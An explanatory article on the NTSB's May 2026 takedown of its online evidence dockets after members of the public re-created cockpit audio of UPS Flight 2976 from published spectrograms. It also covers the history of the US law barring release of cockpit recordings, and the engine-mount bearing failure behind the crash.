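# The NTSB docket shutdown of May 2026 and the re-created cockpit audio of UPS Flight 2976

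## The NTSB, its public docket and the cockpit voice recorder

On 4 November 2025 UPS Flight 2976, a cargo jet bound for Honolulu, crashed just after take-off from Louisville, Kentucky, killing three crew members and 12 people on the ground. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, opened a two-day public hearing on the crash on 19 May 2026 and put its evidence online that morning. One file, about an unexplained noise in the cockpit, included spectrograms, which are pictures of sound. By 21 May members of the public had turned those pictures back into approximate cockpit audio, at least one of them with AI tools, and some had posted the results. Federal law forbids the NTSB from releasing cockpit recordings. On 21 May the Board took down its whole online archive of evidence, which covered thousands of investigations. By the end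 of the month it had restored public access to most of them, including the UPS file, and was still reviewing 41, according to Michigan Public's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private*.

### The agency and its parties

Congress created the NTSB in 1967. It separated the agency from the Department of Transportation in 1974 because, according to the magazine Airways, an investigation may have to examine the regulators themselves. In aviation the regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes and enforces the rules, certifies aircraft and runs air traffic control. The NTSB has none of those powers. It investigates accidents, determines their "probable cause" and recommends changes, which the FAA, an airline or a manufacturer can decline to make.

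A finding of probable cause does not assign legal blame. In *Opening Remarks at the NTSB Investigative Hearing on UPS Flight 2976*, the chair of the Board, Jennifer Homendy (2026), ruled out any questions about fault, outside litigation or liability. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49*, the Board gives up priority in the investigation to the FBI if the Attorney General determines, after consulting the chair, that an accident may have been an intentional criminal act.

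The NTSB is small for its workload, with about 400 employees. *The Investigative Process*, published by the agency, puts the number of aviation accidents and incidents at about 1,200 a year, while its *The Party System* (2025) puts it at about 2,000. The staff cannot know every engine, airframe and maintenance manual, so the NTSB borrows expertise by making other organisations "parties" to an investigation. The FAA is a party to every aviation case by law. The NTSB chooses the others, usually the operator, the manufacturers and the unions. For Flight 2976, the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* lists the FAA, UPS, Boeing, the engine maker GE Aerospace, the Independent Pilots Association and the airline division of the Teamsters union. Their specialists joined groups on structures, engines, maintenance, hazardous materials and other subjects, each under an NTSB chairman.

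One weakness of this arrangement is that the company that knows a part best often has the most to lose from what investigators find in it. The NTSB therefore lets parties help gather facts but keeps them out of the conclusions. A party cannot send lawyers or withhold relevant information, and under the form its representatives sign, it can lose its status for conduct that harms the investigation. Each party checks the factual report of the group it sat in, but NTSB staff do the analysis without the parties. The statute also bars other federal agencies, including the FAA, from taking part in the Board's decision on probable cause.

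Parties also agree to leave publicity to the NTSB. Under the NTSB's *Media Relations Following a Major Transportation Accident or Incident* (2024), an airline may tell reporters when it bought the aircraft, but it may not describe the final moments of the flight or guess at what the investigation will focus on. As a result, the public learns most of what investigators find only months later, in a single release.

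### From preliminary report to final vote

A major investigation begins with a "go-team", which typically spends four to ten days at the site. Roughly a month after the accident, the NTSB issues a preliminary report, which contains facts from the scene and no analysis. The NTSB's *Media Resources*, a page of advice for the press, advises journalists not to use the report to speculate about the cause. In the UPS case, the NTSB followed the preliminary report with an *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* in January 2026.

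Meanwhile the groups examine wreckage, interview witnesses and read maintenance records, and each group's chairman writes a factual report. These reports go into the public docket, the online file for the case. The Board publishes them on the first day of the investigative hearing or, if it doesn't hold one, when most of them are ready.

An NTSB hearing is somewhat like a trial, with sworn witnesses and, where necessary, subpoenas. But the NTSB describes it as wholly fact-finding, and Board members do not deliberate or decide anything there. At the hearing on 19 and 20 May 2026, the NTSB's technical panel asked questions first, followed by the parties and then the Board members. The five parties were Boeing, the FAA, the Teamsters, UPS and ST Engineering San Antonio Aerospace, a maintenance company. GE and the pilots' association were parties to the wider investigation but not to the hearing.

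Late in the process, the parties may file submissions with their own proposed findings, cause and recommendations, which the NTSB also adds to the docket. It posted a batch for Flight 2976 on 1 July 2026. *UPS never required inspection of part that failed before engine flew off* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, said the submissions showed that UPS had not required the closer inspections Boeing recommended. UPS replied that Boeing had wrongly told it the fault did not endanger flight. The Board's members settle such disagreements and vote on a staff draft at a public meeting. The Board has five members when every seat is filled, all nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate.

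The NTSB tries to finish an investigation within 12 to 24 months. In July the Associated Press expected the final report on Flight 2976 late in 2026 or early in 2027. The docket opened in May, so readers got the evidence at least half a year before the Board's expected explanation of it.

### The docket and its readers

The NTSB began putting all its accident dockets on its website on 1 June 2009, under a plan to handle freedom-of-information requests better (Wood 2009, *NTSB puts accident dockets online*). The acting chairman, Mark Rosenker, argued that easy access could only improve the agency's reputation for thoroughness.

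The docket for Flight 2976 held thousands of pages of reports, video of the engine coming off the wing, a transcript of the cockpit recording and a PDF analyzing the recording's sound, according to a CNN story in The Seattle Medium. Dockets also contain photographs and interviews. *Preparing for NTSB Investigative Interviews*, an article by lawyers on JD Supra, notes that the NTSB files each interview under the witness's name, where anyone can read it online.

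The docket lets families see the evidence for themselves. They can attend a hearing, but only invited witnesses may speak there, and families cannot address the Board at its final meeting. Journalists use dockets to compare what companies tell investigators, as the Associated Press did in July. Lawyers read them for facts, although the Board does not assign liability. Party representatives sign a form, reprinted in the NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorder Handbook for Aviation Accident Investigations* (2019), acknowledging that factual information from an investigation may be used in litigation, within limits set by law.

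Researchers need records from many accidents to make comparisons. *Some of Our CVR Data Are Missing* (Cookson, 2025) examines 92 airline accidents and incidents between 2014 and 2024 in which investigators lacked relevant cockpit sound, a comparison that would be hard to make if agencies published only their conclusions. Pilots also read the files, for professional reasons or out of curiosity. Scott Manley, a pilot, engineer and YouTuber, noticed the spectrograms in the UPS docket and suggested publicly that the sound might be recoverable from them.

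All these readers lost access when the Board closed the system, including those interested in accidents with no cockpit recording.

### The two recorders

Large commercial aircraft carry two "black boxes", usually in the tail, where they are most likely to survive. The flight data recorder stores altitude, airspeed, heading, flap position and many other measurements. Newly built aircraft must record at least 88 of these parameters, and some recorders handle more than 1,000. The cockpit voice recorder (CVR) stores sound on four channels. One of its sources is an area microphone, usually on the overhead panel between the pilots. Both recorders can withstand an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity and 30 minutes in a fire at 1,100°C, according to the NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)*.

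The flight data recorder on Flight 2976 held about 63 hours of data, covering 24 flights and some 450 parameters, while the cockpit voice recorder (CVR) held only two hours and four minutes of audio. That was ample for a flight that ended so soon after take-off. On other aircraft, a CVR that keeps running after an event can record over it, especially if it is an older 30-minute unit.

The cockpit voice recorder (CVR) picks up the pilots' conversation and radio calls, as well as alarms, engine noise, the landing gear, a seat sliding on its rails and the motor of a windscreen wiper. Investigators want these other sounds because the flight data recorder stores only what the aircraft's sensors send it. If a part starts to rattle or squeal and no sensor monitors it, the CVR may have the only record of it.

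Investigators can also take measurements from the sound on a recording. Rotating machinery produces tones whose pitch depends on its speed. If a fan with 40 blades turns 50 times a second, a blade passes any given point 2,000 times a second, and the fan gives off a tone at 2,000 hertz. An investigator who finds that tone on the recording and knows the number of blades can calculate the engine's speed. The NTSB calls this a sound spectrum study. Under good conditions, investigators can use it to determine engine speed, identify the noise of meshing gears or determine the aircraft's speed over the ground. They can also time an event more precisely than a person listening with a clock.

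Two noises on the Flight 2976 recording show how much the difficulty of identifying a sound can vary. One was a repeating bell, which is easy to recognise. Three days after the crash, Board member Todd Inman told reporters that it began about 37 seconds after the crew applied take-off thrust and continued for 25 seconds, until the recording ended (AVweb, *NTSB Friday Updates on UPS MD-11 Crash*). The other was a high-pitched ringing that started just after the nose lifted for take-off. Investigators still had not identified its source when the hearing closed.

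### Making the transcript

The public learns what is on a CVR mainly through a transcript. Godlewski notes in *FLYING* magazine that dockets often contain a transcript but never the recording. The NTSB's 2019 handbook guides staff in producing transcripts, but they may depart from that guidance when a case requires it.

First, a specialist at the laboratory in Washington copies the whole recording without filters. The specialist then plays it to the directors of the NTSB's Office of Research and Engineering and Office of Aviation Safety, or to their deputies. They decide whether it merits a full transcript or only a summary, and how much of it to cover. If they want a transcript, the NTSB convenes a CVR group. It must invite the FAA, and it usually invites the manufacturer, the operator and the pilots' union. Each party ordinarily sends one person. At least one member should be a pilot qualified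 on the type of aircraft, and it helps to have somebody who knows the crew's voices. Surviving crew members may not join. They can listen later and comment, but the group does not change the transcript in response.

The group works in a secure listening room, and its members sign a nondisclosure agreement before they begin. They listen to the whole recording once without a pause. Then they write down each word and recognisable sound, with its time and source, which can take several days. Members may not discuss the recording outside the room, even during a break, and at the end the chairman collects and destroys all notes.

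The group records facts, and the NTSB handbook forbids any analysis or interpretation in the transcript. The group describes noises with the cautious phrase "sound similar to…", which it may complete only when a noise is distinctive enough to identify from the sound alone. Clicks and thumps call for particular care. If members hear the same moment differently, the transcript may give both versions.

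The group's draft contains everything the crew said in the chosen portion. The two directors then review it and may cut swearing and talk unrelated to the accident, marking each cut with a note. The edited version goes into the docket.

A transcript also omits most information about how a remark sounded, including how fast or loudly the pilot spoke, whether the voice shook, and what noise was in the background. The group could not easily add these details, because calling a pilot calm or frightened is an interpretation. Brazy (2003), in the NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorder Group Chairman's Factual Report* on a commuter crash in Charlotte, North Carolina, cautioned readers against drawing conclusions from the transcript alone. After hearing re-created audio from Flight 2976, Manley told NPR that the pilots sounded calmer than they had seemed in the transcript. This is one listener's impression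 of an imperfect copy, but it concerns the kind of information a transcript omits.

An unidentified noise is even harder to describe in words. The phrase "sound similar to" requires a comparison, and the investigators had none for the ringing on Flight 2976. They turned to a sound spectrum study. The docket that opened on 19 May included the study and its images.

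## How US law came to keep cockpit recordings from the public

In October 1982, Congress barred the NTSB from releasing cockpit recordings. The historical notes to the statute, which ProPublica reprints in *49 USC 1114(c)*, list the 1990 version of the ban as a restatement. The 1990 law mainly added rules for judges, because a judge's order had put the recording from a 1988 crash in Dallas on the air. News accounts usually trace the secrecy to that crash and the 1990 law instead, as Michigan Public did in its story on the UPS audio.

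### The ban of 1982

By the early 1980s, US airline pilots had worked with cockpit recorders for more than a decade. They complained publicly about how soon the Board published what they said. In January 1982 an Air Florida jet crashed in Washington, and the Board released a transcript of the crew's conversation a few weeks before its hearing. Many pilots resented this, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Inside Report (3)*, published that April. A spokesman for the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the largest pilots' union, told the paper that a recording is incomplete evidence by itself, and that people who read or hear it start looking for meaning in every comma and hesitation. Pilots wanted the Board to release the material only as part of a full inquiry.

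In October 1982, Congress passed *Public Law 97-309*, mainly to extend an aviation insurance programme for five years. In section 2, it ordered the Board to withhold cockpit voice recordings and transcripts "in whole or in part", except for the portions of a transcript that the Board considered "relevant and pertinent". The Board had to publish those portions at its public hearing, and no later than 60 days after the accident. It could also refer to a recording at any time when making safety recommendations.

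The 1982 law gave pilots only part of what they had asked for. It kept the sound from the public, but its 60-day limit could require the Board to release a transcript long before a hearing. Under that limit, the transcript for UPS Flight 2976 would have been due in the first days of January 2026, more than four months before the hearing opened. The law also did not address whether courts could use the recordings as evidence in lawsuits.

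### Delta Flight 1141

On 31 August 1988 Delta Air Lines Flight 1141, a Boeing 727, crashed on take-off from Dallas/Fort Worth, killing 14 of the 108 people on board. The crew had not extended the flaps and slats, the movable surfaces that give a wing extra lift at low speed. All three pilots survived. The Board published a transcript of the 30-minute cockpit recording but left out about 10 minutes that it considered irrelevant to the crash.

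The missing minutes became public on 1 August 1989. While the aircraft waited to depart, the crew had chatted with a flight attendant about the coming presidential election and earlier accidents, according to the Deseret News' *Flight 1141 crew joked about dating habits*. One crew member joked that they should discuss the flight attendants' love lives so the media would find something juicy on the recorder if they crashed. He was referring to a Continental Airlines crash in Denver, after which a similar conversation made the news. The flight attendant died when the Delta plane crashed. Delta had fired the three pilots a month before the conversation became public.

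A Texas judge had ordered the release, and broadcasters played the tape, which also contained screams from just before the crash. Within days the Board voted 5 to 0 to express regret at the order, the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) reported, and members condemned the broadcasts as "lurid entertainment". The FAA and ALPA were already calling for a law to stop such releases. The Board supported them but did not propose wording for the law. It cited safety as its reason, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Release of Air Crash Tapes Opposed*.

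Eight weeks later the Board published its final report on the crash. It named two probable causes: a take-off warning that had failed to sound, and poor cockpit discipline. The finding about discipline is hard to reconcile with the earlier decision to cut the chatter from the transcript as irrelevant.

### What Congress changed in 1990

Congress passed the *Independent Safety Board Act Amendments of 1990* that October. The act kept the ban on disclosure by the Board almost word for word but removed the 60-day limit, which addressed the pilots' 1982 complaint. From then on, the Board would publish the relevant parts of a transcript at its hearing or, if there was no hearing, when it placed most of the other factual reports in the docket.

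In the new part of the law, Congress barred litigants from obtaining cockpit recordings through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side can demand documents and recordings from the other or from outsiders. A judge could allow it only after finding that a party could not get a fair trial without the recording.

In his signing statement of 28 November, Bush (1990) endorsed the aim of protecting the material from "sensationalism and unwarranted disclosure". He also worried that judges would read the law too strictly, and wrote that courts should give "prompt and complete disclosure" to people with an interest in lawsuits over aircraft accidents. On his understanding, the families of the dead might hear a recording in court that the public could not hear on television.

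### Privacy, integrity and candour

Officials and pilots have defended the secrecy by arguing that it protects privacy, the integrity of investigations and candour in the cockpit. Some of these arguments can justify much more secrecy than others.

Privacy is the most straightforward reason for the ban. The recorder picks up everything the crew say at work, including their last words in a fatal crash. The NTSB justifies the ban by the "highly sensitive nature" of cockpit conversation, and Homendy also cited respect for bereaved families when she defended it in May 2026. Lawyers who want more disclosure find the pilots' position exaggerated. In *Cockpit Image Recorders*, Rapoport and Richter (2005) countered the unions' resistance to cockpit cameras by noting that bankers, shop clerks and blackjack dealers all work on video. The comparison is fair as a point about being watched at work but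 less persuasive about publication, since a shop's camera rarely records the clerk's death, and nobody expects a federal agency to release the footage when it does.

In 1982, ALPA made the argument from integrity, that a recording heard alone encourages theories that the wreckage and flight data may later contradict. The Board also relies on pilots' unions and airlines to help identify voices, and they might be less willing to help if they expected to hear the tape on the news. The risk of premature theories is a reason to delay releasing the sound, but it doesn't explain why the sound should still be withheld after the Board has published its final report.

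The argument most closely tied to safety is that pilots who expect a broadcast might say less to each other or switch the recorder off, and investigators would lose evidence. There is very little to support this. The Christian Science Monitor reported in 1982 that the Aviation Safety Institute, a group in Ohio, had received anonymous calls from several pilots who said some of their colleagues were turning the recorder off after the pre-take-off checklist and on again after landing. ALPA replied that it did not condone the practice and had no reports of any specific incident. The pilots' accounts were secondhand and date from a dispute over transcripts.

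The Delta recording is, if anything, evidence of the opposite. That crew knew the recorder was running and that such talk had reached the press before, but they joked about it and kept chatting. This is only one crew, though, and the 1989 broadcasts may have made later crews more careful.

Wolk (2000), an aviation lawyer, rejected the safety case for privacy entirely in *NTSB Chairman Fails to Understand Why Privacy Relating to Cockpit Voice Recorder*. He argued that Congress had acted because the pilots' union lobbied it after a series of embarrassing tapes. He thought exposing idle talk and poor flying would make pilots discuss the problem and so improve safety. The newspaper reports of 1989 support his account of the lobbying, though the FAA and the Board also wanted the law. He offered no more evidence that exposure improves safety than his opponents had for their claim about candour.

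Research would have a hard time settling the matter, because recorders tape over their oldest sound and ordinary flights leave no archive for comparing how crews talked before and after 1990. The published transcripts also complicate the argument, because they make a pilot's relevant words public anyway. If a crew fears embarrassment over what it said, the officials who cut irrelevant talk from the transcripts protect it more than the ban on sound does, though the ban also keeps the crew's voices private.

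### Section 1114(c) today

The ban is now in section 1114(c) of title 49 of the US Code. It is an exception to section 1114(a), which requires the Board to make its records available to anyone who asks for an identifiable item and pays a reasonable cost, unless another provision protects the records.

Subsection (c)(1) of the US Code's *Disclosure, availability, and use of information* (2019) forbids the Board to release to the public "any part" of a cockpit voice or video recording, or transcripts of "oral communications by and between flight crew members and ground stations". The prohibition applies only to the Board, and only to accidents "investigated by the Board". Because it covers only public disclosure, investigators can play a recording to the party representatives who help transcribe it.

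Under subsection (c)(2), an exception to (c)(1), the Board "shall make public" any part of a transcript that it decides is relevant, on the timetable set in 1990. When the Board opened its hearing on Flight 2976 on 19 May 2026, it therefore had to release the relevant parts of the transcript, but (c)(2) did not require it to release the sound spectrum study that day. Subsection (c)(3) leaves the Board free to refer to recordings in safety recommendations.

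Congress has changed the text three times since 1990. In 1994, when it reorganised title 49, it replaced "in whole or in part" with "any part of". According to the official notes, such changes were made for clarity or to remove unnecessary words.

In 2000, Congress extended the disclosure ban to cockpit video and, in a new subsection (d), to voice and video recordings from trains, ships and road vehicles, but required the Board to publish relevant written descriptions of what a video showed. The Board had asked for video to be covered, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *National Transportation Safety Board Amendments* (2000). The committee said it was not requiring or endorsing cameras, but wanted protection in place in case operators installed them.

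In 2018 Congress required the Board to publish relevant still images from video recorders. Under a new subsection (g), the Board must first take appropriate steps to hide anything that readily identifies a person, including someone who has died. FindLaw's copy of the law, dated January 2024, has the same wording.

Legislators have thus provided for written versions of speech and video, and for pictures taken from video, but never for pictures made from sound.

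### Section 1154 and the courts

Once the Board has determined the probable cause, or otherwise finished the investigation, it can return the recorder and its memory, including the original recording, to the owner, normally the airline. An airline that faces a lawsuit may then have the recording that the Board must withhold. A ban only on releases by the Board would have done little to stop another release like the one in 1989.

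Section 1154 of the US Code bars a party to a lawsuit from using discovery to obtain a cockpit recording, an unpublished part of the transcript or an unpublished still image. A judge can make an exception for a recording, but must first examine it in private and find that the transcript available to the party does not give it enough information for a fair trial, and that it needs the recording itself to get one.

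A judge can order the release of the Board's unpublished transcript only if the recording is unavailable. If the recording survives, the court is supposed to listen to it instead, because it is better evidence than a transcript.

A judge who gives a party access to a recording must also issue a protective order that limits its use to the case and bars sharing it with anyone who does not need it for the case. If the recording becomes evidence, the court must seal it. A separate clause in the same section keeps the Board's own reports out of lawsuits for damages, so each side depends more on the underlying evidence, including recordings.

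The Delta tape is the clearest example of a recording that reached the public through a lawsuit, but that happened before these rules existed. Other tapes have come out since. On 18 January 2000, the television programme Dateline NBC broadcast the last words of the crew of an American Airlines jet that had crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The broadcast angered the largest pilots' union, according to Aviation Week's *Pilots Angered Over CVR Tape Use*, and the chairman of the NTSB protested. But Colombia had led the investigation, so it was unclear whether a ban on recordings from accidents "investigated by the Board" applied.

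### Why freedom-of-information requests fail

Anyone can ask a federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) and sue if the agency refuses. Exemption 3, one of the act's nine exemptions, covers records that another statute protects, if that statute leaves the agency no discretion to release them, sets particular criteria for withholding, or refers to particular types of material to be withheld.

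Section 1114(c) fits Exemption 3 easily because it says the Board "may not" disclose a recording, which leaves the Board no discretion for a requester to challenge. The NTSB puts cockpit tapes first on its list of Exemption 3 material in *Exemptions & Filing a FOIA Appeal*. The US District Court for Colorado reached the same result in *McGilvra v. National Transp. Safety Bd* (1993), after Jack McGilvra sued for the tape of United Airlines Flight 585, which had crashed in Colorado. Later courts and commentators cite that decision as the one that recognised the ban as an Exemption 3 statute. No such statute protected the voice tape of the space shuttle Challenger when The New York Times sued NASA over it in *The New York Times Company v. National Aeronautics and Space Administration* (1987).

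Such requests are rare. The Board invoked section 1114(c) five times in the 2018 fiscal year, according to *Chevron and FOIA Exemption 3 Statutes*, an article on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog.

The case most relevant to the events of 2026 is *Wolk Law Firm v. NTSB* (2019). Wolk's law firm had asked the Board for records from seven investigations, including a video of a cockpit that a passenger had taken on a mobile phone. The Board refused, arguing that the video counted as a "cockpit voice or video recorder recording". The firm replied that a phone is not a cockpit recorder. Judge Eduardo Robreno sided with the Board. The Justice Department's summary of the case quotes him as saying that what matters is the ban on disclosing recordings made of the cockpit, and that "the manner of recording is immaterial".

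Notice & Comment called this practical but wrong. In aviation, a cockpit voice recorder is a specific crash-protected device that must meet precise requirements. If Congress had wanted to cover every recording of a cockpit, the article argued, it could have written "cockpit voice and video recordings". It wrote "recorder recordings" instead, so the word "recorder" must add meaning. The article also noted that the Board takes possession of a built-in recorder after a crash, whereas a passenger's phone belongs to the passenger and is full of private material.

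Robreno did not defer to the Board's view of the statute because he thought FOIA required a judge to consider the question afresh. The blog disagreed with him on that point as well, but the disagreement lost most of its importance in 2024, when the Supreme Court ended the general practice of deferring to agencies on unclear statutes. A court hearing a dispute over a spectrogram would now have to decide for itself what the statute means.

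### How the NTSB guards the sound

The NTSB's 2019 handbook sets strict rules for handling cockpit recordings, based on the assumption that a leak would take the form of sound or words. Only four people have automatic permission to hear a recording: the specialist assigned to it, the investigator in charge and the directors of the two offices that oversee the work. Even Board members need to arrange a session. Everyone who listens signs an audition log, and Board members and staff sign again each time. Surviving crew members who hear their own recording sign the same nondisclosure agreement as the transcript group.

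Investigators may not play the recording at the crash site or at the airline's offices. The specialist can brief the investigator in charge by telephone, but only on a landline or an NTSB mobile, and not through a conferencing service. Nobody may play the recording over the phone or email its contents.

Members of the transcript group can use their phones in the listening room to look up manuals and charts, but they may not text or call, and the laboratory has lockers for the devices. Until the transcript becomes public, each authorised paper copy carries a cover sheet with the reader's name and a mark identifying it as a copy, and it goes back to the specialist to be destroyed. A regional investigator who needs a copy receives it by tracked post in a sealed envelope and keeps it in a locked cabinet. An employee who releases information without authority can face disciplinary action.

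The Board has also widened the range of devices it treats this way. The foreword to an earlier NTSB edition of the handbook mentions only the cockpit voice recorder. The 2019 foreword adds any "other audio device that will be treated similarly", and staff must secure cameras, phones and tape recorders that may have captured cockpit sound. Robreno accepted similar reasoning that year.

Four short paragraphs on sound spectrum studies explain who orders a study, who carries it out, when outside specialists may join and what happens if the parties decline to take part. They contain no instruction to check whether the finished images show speech, or to limit their detail before publication. When the NTSB showed reporters one of its soundproofed rooms in January 2026, NTSB engineer Chris Babcock told them that the agency gave "a really high level of protection to the actual audio". The rules did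 protect the audio, but the NTSB published the images with the study.

### Is a spectrogram part of a recording?

No court appears to have ruled on this. The phone video case is the nearest precedent, but a decision by one district judge does not bind other judges.

On a narrow reading, a spectrogram is a chart that an analyst computes from a recording, not part of the recording itself. It plots the strength of each frequency over time and leaves out the phase, the point each wave has reached in its cycle. Nobody can listen to it without first converting it back into sound. Investigators also use recordings to work out engine speeds and the timing of events, and they publish the results. If everything computed from a recording were "part" of it, those results would be closed to the public too, and the Board could hardly explain an accident in its factual reports. The textual argument in Notice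 & Comment supports the narrow reading, because a statute about the recordings of a particular device does not obviously extend to a picture later made on a laboratory computer.

A broader reading depends on what someone can recover from the image. No one can recover a conversation from an engine speed, but software can produce recognisable speech from a sufficiently detailed spectrogram. The spectrogram leaves out some of the original sound, but so does a compressed audio file, which everyone would still call a recording. Robreno's reasoning fits this view, because if the manner of recording is immaterial, a court could decide that the format is immaterial too.

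The 2018 amendment gives some further support to the broad reading. Congress wrote an express exception allowing the Board to publish still images from cockpit video, which suggests that legislators thought the ban would otherwise cover them. It made no such exception for images made from sound. The comparison is imperfect because a still is a frame taken directly from the video, while a spectrogram is calculated from the audio.

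The sentence is also unclear about what the words "oral communications" describe. They may describe only the transcripts, in which case the ban covers every sound on the recorder. Or they may describe the recordings too, as the word order suggests in the 1982 and 1990 versions, where Congress wrote of "recordings and transcriptions, in whole or in part, of oral communications". On that second reading, the ban would not cover a picture of engine noise alone, however detailed. But this reading would not exempt an image from which people recovered pilots' voices.

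The broad reading seems to fit Congress's purpose better, at least for an image that yields intelligible speech. But it would make the legality of publishing an image depend on the software available to the people who download it. A study that was harmless when the Board released it could become a forbidden disclosure years later, even if the image stayed the same.

The narrow reading would clear the Board of having broken the law in May 2026, but it would also prevent the Board from using Exemption 3 to refuse later requests for such images. The Board would have to rely on other exemptions, such as the one for personal privacy. In the 2019 case, Robreno found that the privacy of the dead and their relatives outweighed a minimal public interest in autopsy reports and death-scene photographs. A judge might not reach the same conclusion about a sound spectrum study.

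The NTSB did not take a clear position on whether the law covered the images themselves. In its *Docket Status* notice, it said that federal law prohibits the release of cockpit audio and described the re-created audio as "approximations" of it.

### People outside the Board

Section 1114(c) restricts only the Board, however a spectrogram is classified. It does not apply to someone who downloads a public file, turns it into sound and posts the result, because that person is not disclosing anything on the Board's behalf.

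Section 1155 of the US Code sets a civil penalty of up to $1,000 for each day of a violation, but only for violations of certain listed sections, and section 1114 is not one of them. Section 1155 also makes it a crime, with up to ten years in prison, to remove, conceal or withhold part of a crashed aircraft or property that was on board, but those acts are very different from downloading an image from a government website.

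The other restraints depend on a person's connection to the case. Party representatives have signed agreements and can lose their place in an investigation. Litigants who obtain a recording under section 1154 are subject to the judge's order. Members of the public who opened the docket on 19 May had signed nothing and were under no order, so Homendy had to ask the social media platforms to take the clips down. A pilot's family might have a claim under state privacy law against whoever posted the audio, but the Board would have no part in it.

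## The crash of UPS Flight 2976 and its investigation, from November 2025

The NTSB opened a hearing on 19 May 2026 to find out why a steel bearing in an engine mount had broken, and why earlier breaks in the same part had not alarmed Boeing, UPS or the FAA. Cockpit sound was a side issue at the hearing.

### From take-off to impact

The aircraft was a McDonnell Douglas MD-11F, the freighter version of a wide-body jet with an engine under each wing and a third at the base of the tail fin. It dated from 1991 and had flown almost 93,000 hours. The first officer, who was flying, had about 9,200 hours of experience, including 994 in the MD-11. The captain and the relief officer each had thousands of hours in the MD-11.

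The tower cleared the flight for take-off at about 5:11 p.m., and the jet rolled down the runway normally until the nose lifted. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, airport cameras then filmed the left engine tearing away from the wing with its pylon, the structure that holds the engine in place. The engine caught fire, passed over the fuselage and fell to the ground. Another fire started on the wing where the pylon had been and burned until the crash.

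In January 2026 the NTSB published flight recorder data for the flight's last seconds. At 5:13:11 p.m. the readings from the left engine became unreliable. The recorder then registered a fire in that engine and higher throttle settings on the other two. The data end about 20 seconds later. For nearly all of that time the jet's ground speed was about 184 knots (341 km/h), but it hardly climbed. The radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground directly, never showed more than about 30 feet. The aircraft's last position broadcast put it at 100 feet. Both heights are well below the top of the control tower, where a witness watched the jet fail to rise.

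The jet cleared the blast fence beyond the runway. Its left main landing gear then hit the roof of a UPS warehouse, and the jet came down on a storage yard and two more buildings, one of them a petroleum recycling plant. Wreckage lay across about 3,000 feet (900 metres), and fire destroyed most of the aircraft.

Airliners must be able to continue a take-off after one engine fails, so the loss of thrust does not by itself explain why the jet stayed so low. Some outside experts saw flames coming from the tail engine on video and suggested that it had sucked in debris. The flight data show only minor disturbances in that engine's speed, while the right engine sped up and ran steadily until about three seconds before the end. The NTSB assigned the question to an aircraft performance study, which would also examine how the jet handled without its left engine and pylon.

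In November 2025, the Board said little about the cockpit voice recorder beyond Inman's description of the persistent bell in the last 25 seconds of the recording. The flight data recorder registered an engine fire in roughly the same seconds, so the bell was probably a fire warning. The published timings are too coarse to show whether the bell started before or after the engine came off, because the two recorders may not have stopped at the same instant. The NTSB did not mention the bell or the ringing that investigators could not identify in its preliminary report.

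### The dead and the injured

The crash killed the three pilots and 12 people on the ground, 15 people in all. In November the NTSB counted 14 dead and 23 injured, two of them seriously. One of those two died on Christmas Day, 51 days after the crash.

The number of people injured on the ground is therefore 23 including the man who later died, or 22 without him. Some reports mix the two counts. The Associated Press article *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed before engine flew* (Funk, 2026) gave 15 dead and 23 more injured, which counts the man twice. Others kept the November figures. FLYING's *NTSB Focuses on Maintenance Procedures on First Day of UPS Crash Hearing* has 14 dead, and the NTSB (2026) still listed 11 deaths on the ground in a notice of 12 May. Federal accident-reporting rules treat an injury as fatal only if the person dies within 30 days, which probably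 explains the Board's lower number.

### How the engine came off

The pylon of an MD-11 connects to the wing through a forward mount, a thrust link and an aft mount. The thrust link carries most of the engine's push. The aft mount, where the failure occurred, consists of two fittings bolted together. Each fitting has a lug, a thick loop of metal, and the two lugs sit one behind the other around a single spherical bearing.

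The bearing is a steel ball inside a ring called the race, and it works somewhat like a ball-and-socket joint. A bolt attaches the ball to a clevis, a forked bracket on the underside of the wing, so part of the load on the engine passes through the lugs, the race, the ball and the bolt before it reaches the wing. According to hearing testimony reported in NTD's *NTSB Hearing on UPS Cargo Crash Reveals Systemic Gaps in Aircraft Safety*, the joint's slight movement reduces stress in the surrounding metal.

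The inner surface of the race had a lubrication groove. At the NTSB's laboratory, investigators found that fatigue cracks had started along the edge of this groove, around the whole circumference. A fatigue crack grows a little each time the metal takes a load, even if no single load is heavy enough to break it. These cracks had spread across about 75% of the fracture before the remaining metal gave way all at once, splitting the race into a front ring and a back ring.

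David Springer, senior director of engineering at UPS, testified that the accident resulted from a broken race damaging the lugs that held it, according to Aviation Week's *ups accident probe finds trail missed clues*. Each of the two lugs had broken in two places, and investigators found fatigue cracks at three of the four breaks. The fourth, on the outboard side of the forward lug, had snapped under too much load, presumably once the cracked sections could no longer carry their share. With both lugs broken, the aft mount was no longer attached to the wing.

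In the preliminary report, the NTSB listed one similar event. On 25 May 1979, American Airlines Flight 191, a DC-10, lost its left engine and pylon as it lifted off from Chicago O'Hare. It climbed to about 325 feet, rolled left and crashed, killing 271 people on board and two on the ground. McDonnell Douglas developed the MD-11 from the DC-10, and the two aircraft have similar pylons, but the causes seem to differ. Investigators blamed the 1979 separation on improper maintenance, and no one has suggested that a broken bearing race started it. The 1979 crash showed what could happen if the mount failed, but it gave no particular reason to suspect this bearing.

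### What Boeing told the airlines

In 2008 Boeing, which had merged with McDonnell Douglas, wrote to MD-11 operators about broken bearings. It revised the letter in 2011 to describe four failures on three aircraft, all starting at the groove. Boeing had concluded that such a failure "would not result in a safety of flight condition". It offered a new bearing without the groove and recommended fitting it when an old one was no longer serviceable, but it did not forbid airlines from fitting another of the old design. The bearing on Flight 2976 appears to have been of the old design.

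The 2011 letter also told airlines how mechanics could spot a failure. The race normally sits flush with the lugs, but if it splits, its two halves can slide outwards, so Boeing added a check for a protruding race to the maintenance manual. This check could catch a bearing that had already broken and moved, but probably not one that was still cracking. Funk also reports that mechanics have trouble seeing problems in these bearings without removing the engine.

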